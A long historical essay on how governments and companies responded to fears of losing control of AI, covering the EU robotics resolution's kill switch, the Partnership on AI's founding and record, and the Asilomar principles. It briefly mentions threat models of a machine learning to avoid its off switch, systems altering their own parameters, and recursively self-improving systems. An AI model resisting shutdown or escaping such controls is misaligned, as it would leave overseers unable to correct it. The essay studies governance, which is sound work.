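Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, made the strongest official statement of the fear. In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a draft of 31 May 2016, she warned that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades. Unless people prepared for this, she wrote, it could threaten their ability to control their own creation, and perhaps the survival of the species (Delvaux, 2016).

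The European Parliament adopted a revised text on 16 February 2017, by more than three votes to one according to its *Civil law rules on robotics*. The final version, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), omits the earlier warning about control and survival and says only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term". Members still considered it essential to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times", a demand that follows from the fear of losing control. They also asked for research into possible long-term risks.

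The best-known proposal was for an off switch. Silicon Republic reported that designers should build in ways to take an intelligent robot offline if necessary. AFP's story *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017) described a switch for use at the smallest sign of danger, and quoted Delvaux saying that a legal framework was urgent to ensure that robots "will remain in the service of humans". The provision is in a model licence for designers, in an annex to the resolution. Under the annex, engineers should also consider whether a robot's actions can be undone, because a machine cannot be fully controlled if its mistakes are permanent. The annex does not cover the harder problem of a machine that learns to avoid its switch, which Orseau and Armstrong had studied.

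Most of the resolution is about who pays when a robot causes damage. Under the existing rules, a victim had to trace the harm to a defect or to somebody who could have foreseen it. The members thought this would fail with robots that learn from their own experience, because their actions might be impossible to foresee. They also wanted a European agency for robotics and AI, a register of advanced robots, and a "black box" in each of these robots to record the reasoning behind its decisions. According to EUbusiness, they asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to follow job trends closely and consider whether tax and welfare systems could cope.

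### Beijing, and a bill in Congress

In July 2017, China's State Council issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which aims to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan calls for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", and for laws and methods of assessing AI safety by 2025. Officials are to concentrate on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the longer term.

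Chinese officials also use the word "controllable" for technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off or tamper with, so its use in the plan may not be a response to Hawking and Musk. The plan does not describe a machine that resists correction, but it asks officials to forecast risks and prevent them early, and it treats control as a condition of the whole programme. In this respect it is closer to the European resolution than to the American report. It instructed ministries and local governments, so companies had to wait for the laws it promised.

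In December 2017 members of both parties in the United States Congress introduced the FUTURE of AI Act. The bill defined AGI in nearly the same words as the White House report, but it would only have created a committee to advise the Department of Commerce. It listed subjects for the committee to study, including competitiveness, jobs, bias and legal responsibility, but not loss of control. Congress never passed the bill.

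### How likely was regulation in September 2016?

None of these texts imposed a duty on companies. The claim that the founders of the Partnership on AI acted to avoid regulation must therefore refer to rules they expected, and in September 2016 there were few signs that any were coming.

On 6 September 2016, the White House published comments opposing broad regulation. A Stanford panel gave similar advice that month. A British parliamentary committee agreed on 13 September that sector-wide rules were premature, and published this view in October. On 20 September, the US Department of Transportation issued non-binding guidance on automated vehicles, including a 15-point safety assessment.

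Two sets of binding rules did exist. An American rule on small drones, in force since 29 August, required a licensed operator to keep the aircraft in sight and below 400 feet. This was a legal duty to keep a machine under human control, but it did not cover the kind of AI that worried Hawking. The European Union had also adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which would apply from 2018. The Commons committee expected it to let people ask for an explanation of automated decisions about them. The regulation mattered a great deal to Google and Facebook, but it had already passed, so a joint body on AI could not have stopped it.

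Delvaux's draft was the most serious threat. Any company that followed European politics could have known about it, because a parliamentary working group had been preparing it since 2015, according to the European Parliament's *European civil law rules in robotics*. But the Parliament cannot propose EU laws. It can only ask the Commission to do so, and the Commission may refuse if it gives reasons, as EUbusiness explained. When the resolution came, the research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, called it crucial but stressed investment and an existing partnership with industry, according to The Parliament Magazine. The resolution's definition of a smart robot also required "at least a minor physical support", which would have excluded AlphaGo, Tay and most of the software the Partnership's founders sold. The EU did not pass a general law on AI until 2024.

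Some people in industry wanted rules. Innovate UK told the Commons committee of a "genuine request" from researchers and businesses for legal and ethical governance that would help them plan. Dave Coplin of Microsoft wanted a government "safety net" so that people could be held to account for the AI they built. The trade association techUK agreed that legal frameworks were vital, but warned that too much regulation so early could stifle the industry.

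So a company had little reason in September 2016 to expect a law to prevent loss of control of AI, or a general law on AI, within the next year or two. It might still have wanted to act early, because a rule is easier to discourage before anybody has drafted it. When members of the Commons committee visited DeepMind on 6 June, the company told them it was already talking to other AI developers about standards and best practices. It may have hoped the talks would make legislation seem unnecessary, but a company worried only about safety would also have had reason to mention them.

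By late 2026 officials were stating the fear much more openly. In January 2025 the British government had accepted that the makers of the most powerful models needed binding rules, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham wanted all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

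## Why did rival companies found the Partnership on AI, and what did it do?

In September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google, with its subsidiary DeepMind, founded the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society, although they competed for customers and researchers and no law was about to restrain them. They set it up as a nonprofit to recommend good practice, improve public understanding of AI and let outsiders discuss the subject with the people building it. Journalists quickly connected it with the fear of losing control of AI, which the founders rarely mentioned.

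### From private talks to a public launch

The idea came from the companies' researchers. According to the Partnership on AI's launch website (2016), scientists at the five companies had been discussing the social effects of AI at workshops and conferences, and several of them began informal talks about a joint nonprofit earlier that year. eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016) dates the wider discussions to the previous year or so. DeepMind had mentioned such talks to British legislators in June.

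The public learned of the plan on 1 September from the reporter John Markoff, in The New York Times' *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*. His sources included four people involved in the project who were not authorised to speak about it. The group had no name yet. The companies were circulating a memorandum with a tentative plan to announce it in the middle of the month, and DeepMind had asked to take part separately from Google. (In the end the two shared a seat on the board, which rotates between them each year, according to the Partnership on AI.)

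Somebody briefed by the organisers told Markoff that the Partnership was modelled on the Global Network Initiative, in which companies and campaigners work together on freedom of expression and privacy. The founders copied the initiative's mixed membership but not its independent reviews of how well companies follow its principles.

The companies announced the Partnership on 28 September at an IBM building in New York. In the press release, carried in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), they promised to publish research under an open licence and to give company and non-company members equal numbers of board seats. They also said the Partnership "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". The companies pledged money for several years but did not disclose how much, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore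 Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*. The day after the launch, Microsoft announced a new group of 5,000 people to develop AI.

The board was to have ten members. *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (Parloff, 2016) reported that each company would fill one seat and that people from universities and nonprofits would fill the rest. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, became interim chairs. The other company representatives were Yann LeCun of Facebook, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Ralf Herbrich of Amazon. On launch day the five outside seats were still empty.

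Apple was missing too. SiliconANGLE's *Tech giants form partnership to promote ethical AI development* (2016) quoted Horvitz saying that the founders had been talking to Apple and it was enthusiastic. Apple joined on 27 January 2017, and the Partnership counted it as a founder because it had been involved since before the launch. The announcement, reprinted in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017), also named six outside directors, which brought the board to twelve. The new directors included Dario Amodei of OpenAI, the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*; Subbarao Kambhampati, the president of the AAAI; and Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union. The other three came from Berkeley, the MacArthur Foundation and an economics institute.

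The twelve directors, six from the companies and six from outside, had equal votes. If the board decided by simple majority, neither group could pass a proposal without at least one vote from the other, but either could block one by voting together. That would have let the company directors block any proposal to restrain their own companies.

### What the tenets ask for

The Partnership's members endorse eight principles, which it calls tenets. Partnership on AI's *Tenets* gives the full wording. In brief, members say that they:

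1. will seek to make AI benefit and empower as many people as possible;
2. will educate the public and listen to it;
3. are committed to open research and discussion on the ethical, social, economic and legal effects of AI;
4. believe that AI developers should be accountable to a broad range of people;
5. will involve businesses, so as to understand the concerns of particular industries;
6. will work to protect privacy and security, respect the interests of everyone AI may affect, keep researchers socially responsible, make AI robust, and oppose uses that would violate international conventions or human rights;
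7. believe that people should be able to understand how AI systems work;
8. strive for cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists.

None of the tenets mentions loss of control, superintelligence or switching a system off, and the words "safety" and "control" do not appear in them. The closest is a clause in the sixth tenet, which calls for AI that is "robust, reliable, trustworthy, and operates within secure constraints". On a generous reading, this rules out a machine that resists correction, since it would not be operating within the constraints people set for it. But the clause could equally describe a bank's fraud detector that is well protected against hackers. The tenets do not explain who sets the constraints or how anybody would test them. The seventh tenet might help indirectly, because people can more easily correct a system they understand.

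Most of the tenets describe beliefs and efforts, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken one. The promise to oppose uses of AI that violate human rights is firmer. But when journalists asked about that promise at the launch, Suleyman and Horvitz said the Partnership was not a regulator and would not punish a member that broke its principles, Quartz reported.

The Partnership also had a separate list of goals. In the 2016 version, one goal was to recommend good practice on the "trustworthiness, reliability, and robustness" of AI. By April 2017 this goal also included "containment" and "safety", in the version published with a letter from the chairs, Horvitz and Suleyman (2017), in *Partnership on AI*. Safety researchers use "containment" to mean keeping an AI system isolated so that it cannot act outside limits that people have set, so the word comes closer to the fear of losing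 control than anything in the tenets. Amodei had joined the board between the two versions, but no published document shows who proposed the change. The change added a subject for the Partnership to study but did not require members to contain their AI systems.

People with opposite views about superintelligence welcomed the Partnership. Partnership on AI's *About Us* prints praise from Nick Bostrom, who found it encouraging that industry was taking the initiative, and Oren Etzioni, who looked forward to joining. Etzioni had just published his poll disputing Bostrom's worry. Both could approve because the founders had taken no position on the question that divided them. The Future of Life Institute covered the launch in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016), a more ambitious description than any in the press release, which had not mentioned safety.

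### Calming the public

On launch day, Parloff wrote in Fortune that the Partnership seemed to be aimed, at least in part, at "dispelling and defusing public concerns" about AI. He considered the fear of job losses rational, but the fear of robots ruling the earth irrational or at least premature. Quartz wrote that the group wanted to head off fears of lost jobs, of wealth going only to the few who control AI, and of a superintelligence that seeks world domination. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why tech giants are forming an AI coalition* opened with the fear of a robot takeover. When Apple joined, AFP's *Apple joins group devoted to keeping AI nice* (2017) mentioned Musk's warning that AI could turn on humanity.

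These were the reporters' inferences, whereas the founders themselves talked about trust. Parloff quotes LeCun as saying that industry researchers took people's trust in them very seriously, and Herbrich as hoping to "improve customer trust". According to the launch website, every new technology brings "concerns and confusion". Suleyman (2016) wrote in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* that the benefits of AI depended partly on public engagement, transparency and ethical discussion. None of these statements gives fear of superintelligence as a reason for founding the group.

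The founders clearly cared about public opinion, since improving public understanding was one of their three original goals. Horvitz, whose study of The New York Times had just found an increase in fear of losing control of AI, had been calling for attention to such anxieties since 2014. But a company can want more public trust for many reasons. Vanian (2017), writing four months after the launch in *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group*, also thought the members would benefit from countering negative attitudes to AI, but he mentioned only worries about job losses and privacy.

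### Keeping regulators away

The best evidence that the companies wanted to avoid regulation is in Markoff's report. He wrote that a main concern for people in the industry was that regulators might impose rules on their AI work, "so they are trying to create a framework for a self-policing organization". He did not attribute this to any of his four sources, and it may have been his own summary of what they told him. Kaufman (2016), in *Tech Behemoths Establish Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, later wrote that the group was meant to address two things, worry about regulation and public concern about capable machines, but her article was a short summary for the entertainment industry and cited no founder for this.

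People who spoke to Markoff on the record were more diplomatic. David Kenny, who ran IBM's Watson division, said that government had a role, which IBM respected, but that policies often lag behind technology. Peter Stone, who helped write the Stanford report published that day, said there was "a right way and a wrong way" to regulate.

The promise not to lobby is some evidence against this motive. Quartz contrasted the Partnership with a coalition on self-driving cars that Ford, Google, Uber and others had formed earlier that year, which did lobby legislators. The lack of penalties is also evidence against it, because a group that wanted to convince governments that industry could police itself would have had a stronger case with some means of enforcement. But the founders may have hoped that a forum would be enough, and it might have been, since no general law on AI was in prospect.

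Horvitz testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 November on behalf of Microsoft, one of the partnership's founders. In *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2016) asked the government for research money, access to its data and more training for workers. He thought formal industry standards on ethics might make sense as people gained experience with AI, as long as they did not "impede innovation".

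The harshest account of the motive came from Rodrigo Ochigame, a graduate student who had worked for 14 months at the MIT Media Lab, a member of the Partnership, in an AI ethics group run by the lab's director, Joichi Ito. In The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), Ochigame argued that companies promoted "ethical AI" as part of a strategy to avoid legal restrictions. In Ochigame's account, voluntary principles placed little burden on companies, and they could accept laws that required technical adjustments, such as tests for bias, but they opposed laws that would stop them from selling a product.

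Ochigame's main example was a 2018 Californian bill that would have ended cash bail and relied more on programs like COMPAS, which score how risky defendants are. In April that year, the Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, had assured Congress in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (Lyons, 2018) that the Partnership was not a lobbying organisation, only a resource for policymakers. In November, its staff asked academic members to help write a statement to the state's Judicial Council, explaining that "we believe there is room to impact this legislation". This was an attempt to influence a law, though it may not have been lobbying in the legal sense.

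The draft listed minimum requirements for using the programs responsibly. Their own research had led Ochigame and three colleagues to oppose such programs altogether, and they thought the draft treated a question of justice as a technical fault that better data could fix. The final version added that many experts thought it unjust to detain anyone on the basis of a score alone, without an individual hearing.

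The episode shows that by 2018 the Partnership was prepared to shape legislation. It is weaker evidence of what the founders intended two years earlier, when they faced no such bill.

### What worried the researchers

Some of the founders had been thinking about loss of control for years. Horvitz had convened the AAAI's panel on the subject in 2008, and Suleyman had signed the open letter of 2015 with DeepMind's other founders. Rossi sat on the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board. The Partnership on AI published a statement in which Horvitz described the organisation as the outcome of early discussions among colleagues, which suggests that public relations staff did not start it.

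Horvitz told Xconomy that a company with slightly better algorithms gets far more attention, which drives the whole industry to work harder and faster. He said the Partnership was founded partly because research on the ethics of AI had not kept up. Musk used a similar argument in 2017 to call for a regulator. The Partnership's founders proposed to share research and advice, which might help every company build safer products but would not remove the reward for being first.

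Horvitz came closest to naming loss of control in his Senate testimony. He told the subcommittee about fears that smart systems might change "their own operating parameters and machinery", and said such concerns suggested directions for research. He also cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. But he spent longer on cars, surgery and other uses where an ordinary mistake could kill somebody. He took the subject seriously without sharing Musk's alarm, much as his panel had in 2009.

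Ochigame's account offers some unexpected support for the founders' sincerity. In January 2019 he attended a meeting where Ito and Suleyman discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", though they said they had begun with nobler intentions. Before the meeting, Ito wrote that Suleyman had meant the Partnership to be "much more substantive". People tend to think well of their own motives, and Ochigame is a critic of both men. But Suleyman was admitting in private that his project had turned out badly, so his claim to have wanted something better is more believable than a launch statement would be.

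### Jobs, crashes and bias

Markoff's sources said the researchers had been meeting to discuss matters "more tangible" than an existential threat, such as the effect of AI on jobs, transport and warfare. The founders described similar concerns in their own documents. On the launch website, they answered the question "Why now?" by saying that companies were putting AI into many more products, and that people were discussing its effects on ethics, the economy, privacy and bias. In their 2017 letter, Horvitz and Suleyman began with the safety and trustworthiness of AI and the fairness of its decisions, then turned to jobs. In the Senate, Horvitz listed jobs as the first challenge and safety as the second.

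The companies also had recent accidents to learn from. The Christian Science Monitor mentioned Tay and Google's image recognition software, as well as a fatal crash in Florida that May, in which neither a Tesla's driver nor its automated driving system detected a lorry. Kambhampati told the American broadcaster NPR that companies had sometimes had to make up their own good practice, and that this had not always worked out well. Horvitz told reporters that the founders had discussed sharing their AI training data to make hidden biases easier to avoid.

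Concern about nearer problems is the best-supported of the four explanations, backed by the founders' statements, Markoff's anonymous sources and the Partnership's later work. Some caution is needed, because it is also the explanation founders would have been happiest to give in public. The wish for public trust comes next, since the founders stated it openly, although most of what threatened that trust was closer to Tay than to HAL 9000. The evidence that companies wanted to avoid regulation is thinner but comes from a well-informed reporter. There is good evidence that some founders were interested in loss of control, but hardly any that it was why their companies agreed to pay for the Partnership.

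### Rules made in private

Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, was furious when she read Markoff's article. On her blog, mathbabe, she published a post titled *Tech industry self-regulates AI ethics in secret meetings*, which objected to a sentence saying that the companies wanted AI research to benefit people and not hurt them. She argued that the public could not find out what these unnamed insiders counted as benefit or harm, who they thought might suffer, or how they would measure it. "This should be an open, public discussion", she wrote.

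The founders never answered O'Neil directly, but the structure they announced later that month was a reply of sorts. Outsiders would hold half the seats on the board, and the Partnership would publish its results and much of its discussion. Horvitz told Xconomy that the Partnership would be "fiercely independent". He later said that he and his colleagues had wanted "a deep sense of a democratic process" in their conversations, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI*.

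The outsiders made the Partnership more than an industry club, but the companies had published its tenets before any outside director arrived, and the wording hardly changed afterwards. The companies also provided the original funding through grants. The Partnership's rules stop directors from deciding what its projects conclude, so that a company cannot suppress a finding that would hurt its profits, but this also prevents the six outside directors from voting to strengthen a weak conclusion.

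Much of the discussion stayed private too. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) reported that the Partnership published its list of members but rarely said which of them had contributed to a policy paper. So readers still could not tell what Amazon or Google thought about a particular harm, which was O'Neil's complaint.

One of Ochigame's colleagues wrote in an email that no nonprofit "has any power in" the Partnership. This was an exaggeration, because nonprofit directors could block its decisions. But they could not make a company do anything, so this power was of little use to anyone who wanted companies to change.

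### What it produced

The Partnership on AI started slowly. In 2017 it announced 22 new members, 14 of them nonprofits. They included Human Rights Watch, UNICEF and two institutes that studied long-term risks from AI: Bostrom's at Oxford and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. The board also planned a fellowship, a prize for research papers and a series of technical challenges. The first working groups did not begin until 2018. They dealt with jobs, with fairness and transparency, and with what the Partnership called safety-critical AI.

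This last group came closest to the question of control. Lyons told Congress that it covered AI in areas such as health care and transport, where a fault can kill people. She said that systems replacing human decisions must be safe and "aligned with the ethics and preferences" of the people they affect. Researchers worried about loss of control were also working on alignment, but most of the group's examples were ordinary failures, such as a diagnostic program missing a tumour.

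The programme did produce some technical research, including SafeLife, a simulated world based on the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. SafeLife tests whether a learning program can complete a task without disturbing patterns it was not asked to touch, just as a cleaning robot should clean a room without knocking over a vase. In 2021 the Partnership also published advice on when researchers should hold back work that others could misuse.

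The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership launched in November 2020, collects reports of AI systems that have caused harm or nearly done so. Aviation investigators have long kept similar records so that airlines can learn from each other's crashes. According to Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership*, a timeline of its first ten years, the database has collected more than 1,000 reports. A separate nonprofit took it over in 2022. The database makes accidents harder to forget, but it depends on somebody making them public, and a company that finds a dangerous fault in its own laboratory has no duty to report it to the database.

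In October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT came out, the Partnership published draft guidance on releasing foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Such models did not exist in 2016. The guidance advised developers on managing risks before and after release, and the Partnership intended to update it as models became more capable. In 2025 the Partnership published work on detecting failures in AI agents while they are running, which affects whether people can stop a system in time. By then it had more than 120 members.

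### Baidu and Access Now leave

In October 2018 the search company Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI. The Partnership said Baidu considered it necessary to ensure the "safety and controllability" of AI, and Lyons said that any conversation about the future of AI without China was incomplete. Baidu left less than two years later.

*Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (Knight, 2020) reports that Baidu cited the cost of membership and recent financial pressures for leaving, and that Lyons said the company hoped to return in 2021. The Partnership did not disclose what Baidu had paid, but it had projected revenue of $8.1 million and had 23 for-profit members. Even if those companies had supplied all of the money in equal shares, each would have paid about $350,000. Baidu took in roughly that amount every twelve minutes in 2019, when its revenue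 was $15.4 billion.

The fee alone is therefore a poor explanation for Baidu's departure, though companies do cut small budgets in bad years. Relations between the United States and China were getting worse, and Washington had tightened trade restrictions on several Chinese AI firms, though not on Baidu. An analyst told Knight that the subject of China and AI had become a "hot potato" after Baidu joined. No other Chinese company had joined, so Baidu's departure left the Partnership without a member from China, one of the two countries doing the most to develop AI.

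Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other technology that enables mass surveillance, and did not expect the Partnership ever to support one.

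Lyons told VentureBeat in reply that changing an industry takes a long time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. More than half of its members were by then nonprofits, civic groups or human rights organisations. As evidence of progress, she cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a competition to detect deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI. She said work on fairness and transparency had also influenced how some companies dealt with these problems, but she would not name the companies. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership chose its positions case by case, based on where it could have the most effect.

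By 2020 the Partnership had come out against using risk scores to decide who should stay in jail before trial, a much firmer position than in its Californian draft. It also criticised a program that the American prison service used when deciding whom to release early during the pandemic. Ochigame had pointed out that none of the Partnership's major companies sold risk scores for pretrial decisions, whereas Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon were all in the facial recognition business. On facial recognition, the Partnership published only educational material. Lyons's explanation may have been honest, because a group with such divided members can hardly agree on a ban. But such a group could also agree most easily on restrictions that did not hurt its founders' businesses.

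In June 2020, during the largest protests in the country's history, Amazon and Microsoft announced that they were pausing sales of facial recognition to American police. VentureBeat does not credit the Partnership for these decisions.

### Did any member behave differently?

The best evidence that the Partnership changed something comes from its own timeline. According to the timeline, DeepMind adopted the Partnership's recommendations on using the workers who label training data, and Meta, formerly Facebook, cited its advice on publishing research when releasing a large language model in 2022. In 2024, 16 organisations, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and TikTok, reported on how they were applying the Partnership's rules for images, sound and video made with AI. Conversations among members also led to a separate coalition that develops ways to show where a picture or video came from.

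Some of these examples show real action. A company that publishes an account of how it labels fake videos has done more than sign a tenet, and DeepMind, a founding member, changed how it treated people who worked for it. Meta's citation is weaker evidence, because a company can cite advice that supports what it already planned to do. The Partnership chose these examples itself, and it is hard to know what the companies would have done without it.

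None of them has much to do with loss of control. The timeline lists no case in which a member delayed, restricted or withdrew an AI system because of the Partnership, or let outsiders check that people could stop one. The members kept competing as before. Lyons told VentureBeat in 2020 that the Partnership had produced no research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies, the danger that had alarmed OpenAI's founders, though it had started a project on sharing the wealth from AI more widely.

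In the summer of 2026, as its tenth anniversary approached, the Partnership announced a plan to check whether AI developers keep their promises. It wrote that responsible AI needed "not just commitments, but evidence that they’re being kept". Organisations would describe their actions and results on a public website, and an annual report would assess whether those actions had worked. People from outside the Partnership would help guide the report.

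This would make it more like the Global Network Initiative, which uses independent reviews, a feature the Partnership's founders left out in 2016. But the website relies on organisations to volunteer information about themselves, and a company that has broken a promise has little reason to report it.

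## What did companies promise in writing, and did the promises hold?

In January 2017, three months after the Partnership on AI's launch, the Future of Life Institute invited researchers, company leaders and several critics to Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where Horvitz's panel had met in 2009. Some of the people behind the Partnership signed the resulting list of 23 principles, which dealt with loss of control much more directly than the Partnership's tenets.

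### How the Asilomar principles were made

*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists nearly 160 attendees, including Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google, Suleyman of DeepMind, LeCun of Facebook, and Altman, Sutskever and Amodei of OpenAI. Musk also attended and helped pay for the event. He and Hassabis, whose ambitions greatly worried him, were on the same panel about what would happen if people built human-level AI. Sceptics spoke too. Ng discussed automation and work, Etzioni discussed human-level AI, and Crawford joined Altman on a panel about law.

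The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the drafting of the Asilomar principles. The organisers collected opinions from existing reports on how to manage AI and condensed them into a list, which they revised heavily after surveying the guests. At the conference, small groups argued over the wording, added principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the participants on each version. At least 90 per cent of participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

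Even with at least 90 per cent support for each principle, the share of guests who accepted all 23 could have been anywhere from none to all. If 10 in every 100 guests rejected each principle, there would be 230 rejections per 100 guests, enough for every guest to have rejected at least two. But the objectors were probably often the same people.

Such a high threshold also favours wording that few people would oppose. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a blogger's account of the event, calls most of the drafts "generic platitudes". Some guests rolled their eyes at the exercise, and others nearly came to blows over it.

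People could sign the principles without sharing the fear. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed even though one principle bothered him. It warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, and he thought it implied that superhuman machines were an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI than about Skynet.

Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) reports that more than 1,500 people had signed the principles by the end of January. The total eventually reached 5,720. Hassabis, Musk, LeCun, Sutskever and Amodei all signed, as did Jeff Dean of Google and Tom Gruber of Apple. They signed as individuals, so their signatures did not bind their companies. The organisers said in Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that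 they hoped the principles would provide "aspirational goals".

### What the principles would require

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) includes a principle headed "Human Control": "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". A company following it would have to decide deliberately which decisions to hand over. But the principle does not include a right to take a decision back, so a company that chose to give a machine permanent control of a power grid would have complied with it.

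Patrick Lin, a philosopher who signed the principles, thought the amount of human control should depend on the kind of decision, and that people did not need to control every one. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he gave the example of a car that swerves to avoid a wreck and hits somebody. Nobody blames a human driver for a reflex, but engineers determine a self-driving car's reaction beforehand, when they program or train it.

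Under another principle, designers should be able to assure people that a highly autonomous system's goals match human values. This would require evidence before release, and nobody knew how to produce it in 2017. Lin added that such a match would not help if the owner's values were bad.

Under the principle on risks, planning for a catastrophe should be "commensurate" with its expected impact. Lin asked what this would mean for a disaster with a probability of one in 100 million. Multiplied by the 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, that comes to 75 expected deaths, which would justify a modest budget. But if the calculation also includes a thousand trillion people who might live in future centuries, expected deaths rise to 10 million. Two companies could therefore follow the same principle and spend very different sums.

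The most strongly worded principle requires strict safety and control measures for any system "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could lead to rapid growth. A company that took this seriously would presumably isolate such a system, have people approve each change, and set conditions in advance for stopping, but the principle specifies none of these measures. It also covers only systems designed to improve or copy themselves, so a company whose AI helps write the code for its successor could say that it had designed a programming assistant.

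Under the principle on racing, teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Suppose two companies are level in a race for a prize worth 100. Skipping proper tests saves months but brings a 20 per cent chance of an accident that destroys the prize. If both companies test, each has an even chance of winning, worth 50. If only one skips the tests, it finishes first and can expect 80, while the other gets nothing. If both skip them, each can expect 40. A company therefore gains by skipping the tests whatever its rival does (80 instead of 50, or 40 instead of 0), although both would do better if both tested than if both skipped.

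A promise changes these invented numbers only if breaking it carries a penalty. A fine of more than 40 would make testing the better choice in both cases. Slate Star Codex reports that some guests discussed such races, and concludes that the races call for regulation within a country and cooperation between countries. The guests also realised that they had few contacts among AI researchers in China or Russia.

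In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), the computer scientist Susan Craw said the principle would be hard to police "except, I suppose, by people accepting the principle". The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene said cutting corners is selfish, because people would do it only if they believed most of the benefits would go to themselves. He overlooked a less selfish reason, which is that people may feel obliged to hurry if they believe a rival's victory would be worse for everyone. OpenAI's founders wanted to win partly because they thought this about DeepMind.

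### Four other documents

In December 2016 the IEEE, the largest professional body for electrical and electronic engineers, published *Ethically Aligned Design*, a draft with more than 100 contributors, and asked for public comments. Its chapter on the safety of AGI and superintelligence warns that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, and that safety may be difficult to add to a capable system later. This is close to Russell and Bostrom's argument, but in a document meant for working engineers. The draft also recommends that legislators and courts clarify who is liable for autonomous systems, and that there be a register of who is legally responsible for each one. John Havens, who directed the project, told Conn that careful work on safety standards would help companies build trust and discover better products.

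On 21 August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Musk and Suleyman, published an open letter to the United Nations about autonomous weapons. They warned that such weapons would let people fight wars faster than humans can comprehend, a worry about speed that Wiener had raised long before. They also feared that despots and terrorists would use the weapons and that hackers would take them over. They asked governments to find a way to protect everybody from these dangers. The letter was the only one of these documents in which company leaders asked mainly for government action, though most of the signatories did not sell weapons and had little to lose from a ban. There was still no treaty in September 2026, when ministers and UN officials were calling for negotiations to begin that November, as the Future of Life Institute reported.

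DeepMind opened a research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, in October 2017. Its leaders, Verity Harding and Sean Legassick, had been at Asilomar, and Bostrom was one of its outside advisers. The unit planned to study six subjects, including privacy, the economy, and the misuse and unintended consequences of AI. It promised open, evidence-based research, but it had no power to stop a DeepMind project.

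Three weeks later the Information Technology Industry Council, a Washington trade association, published its AI policy principles. Its members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, the six companies with seats on the Partnership's board. The council wrote that autonomous systems must have safeguards, adjusted to the setting in which each system operates, to ensure that humans can control them. It also urged governments to be cautious about new laws, regulations or taxes that might impede AI, and not to make companies hand over source code or algorithms as a condition of doing business.

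| Document | On keeping control | On regulation |
|---|---|---|
| *Ethically Aligned Design*, December 2016 | A chapter on AGI and superintelligence | Wants clearer liability and a register |
| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | Human control, alignment, strict measures for self-improving systems | Wants good relations with policymakers |
| Founders' letter, August 2017 | Warns of wars too fast for people to follow | Asks governments to act on weapons |
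| DeepMind Ethics & Society, October 2017 | Unintended consequences as a research subject | Takes no position |
| Industry council's principles, October 2017 | Safeguards so that humans can control autonomous systems | Urges caution about new laws |

Only the trade association defended freedom from regulation, and it also stated the duty to keep machines controllable more plainly than the Partnership's tenets did. Accepting that duty supported its case against regulation, because a government has less reason to pass a law if companies already accept the duty. The association did not explain how outsiders could check that a company's safeguards worked. Access to source code would have been one way, but the association did not want governments to demand it as a condition of doing business.

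### Did companies cooperate on safety?

OpenAI made the most specific promise about racing, in a charter it published in April 2018. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and it has continued to compete with Google and Anthropic.

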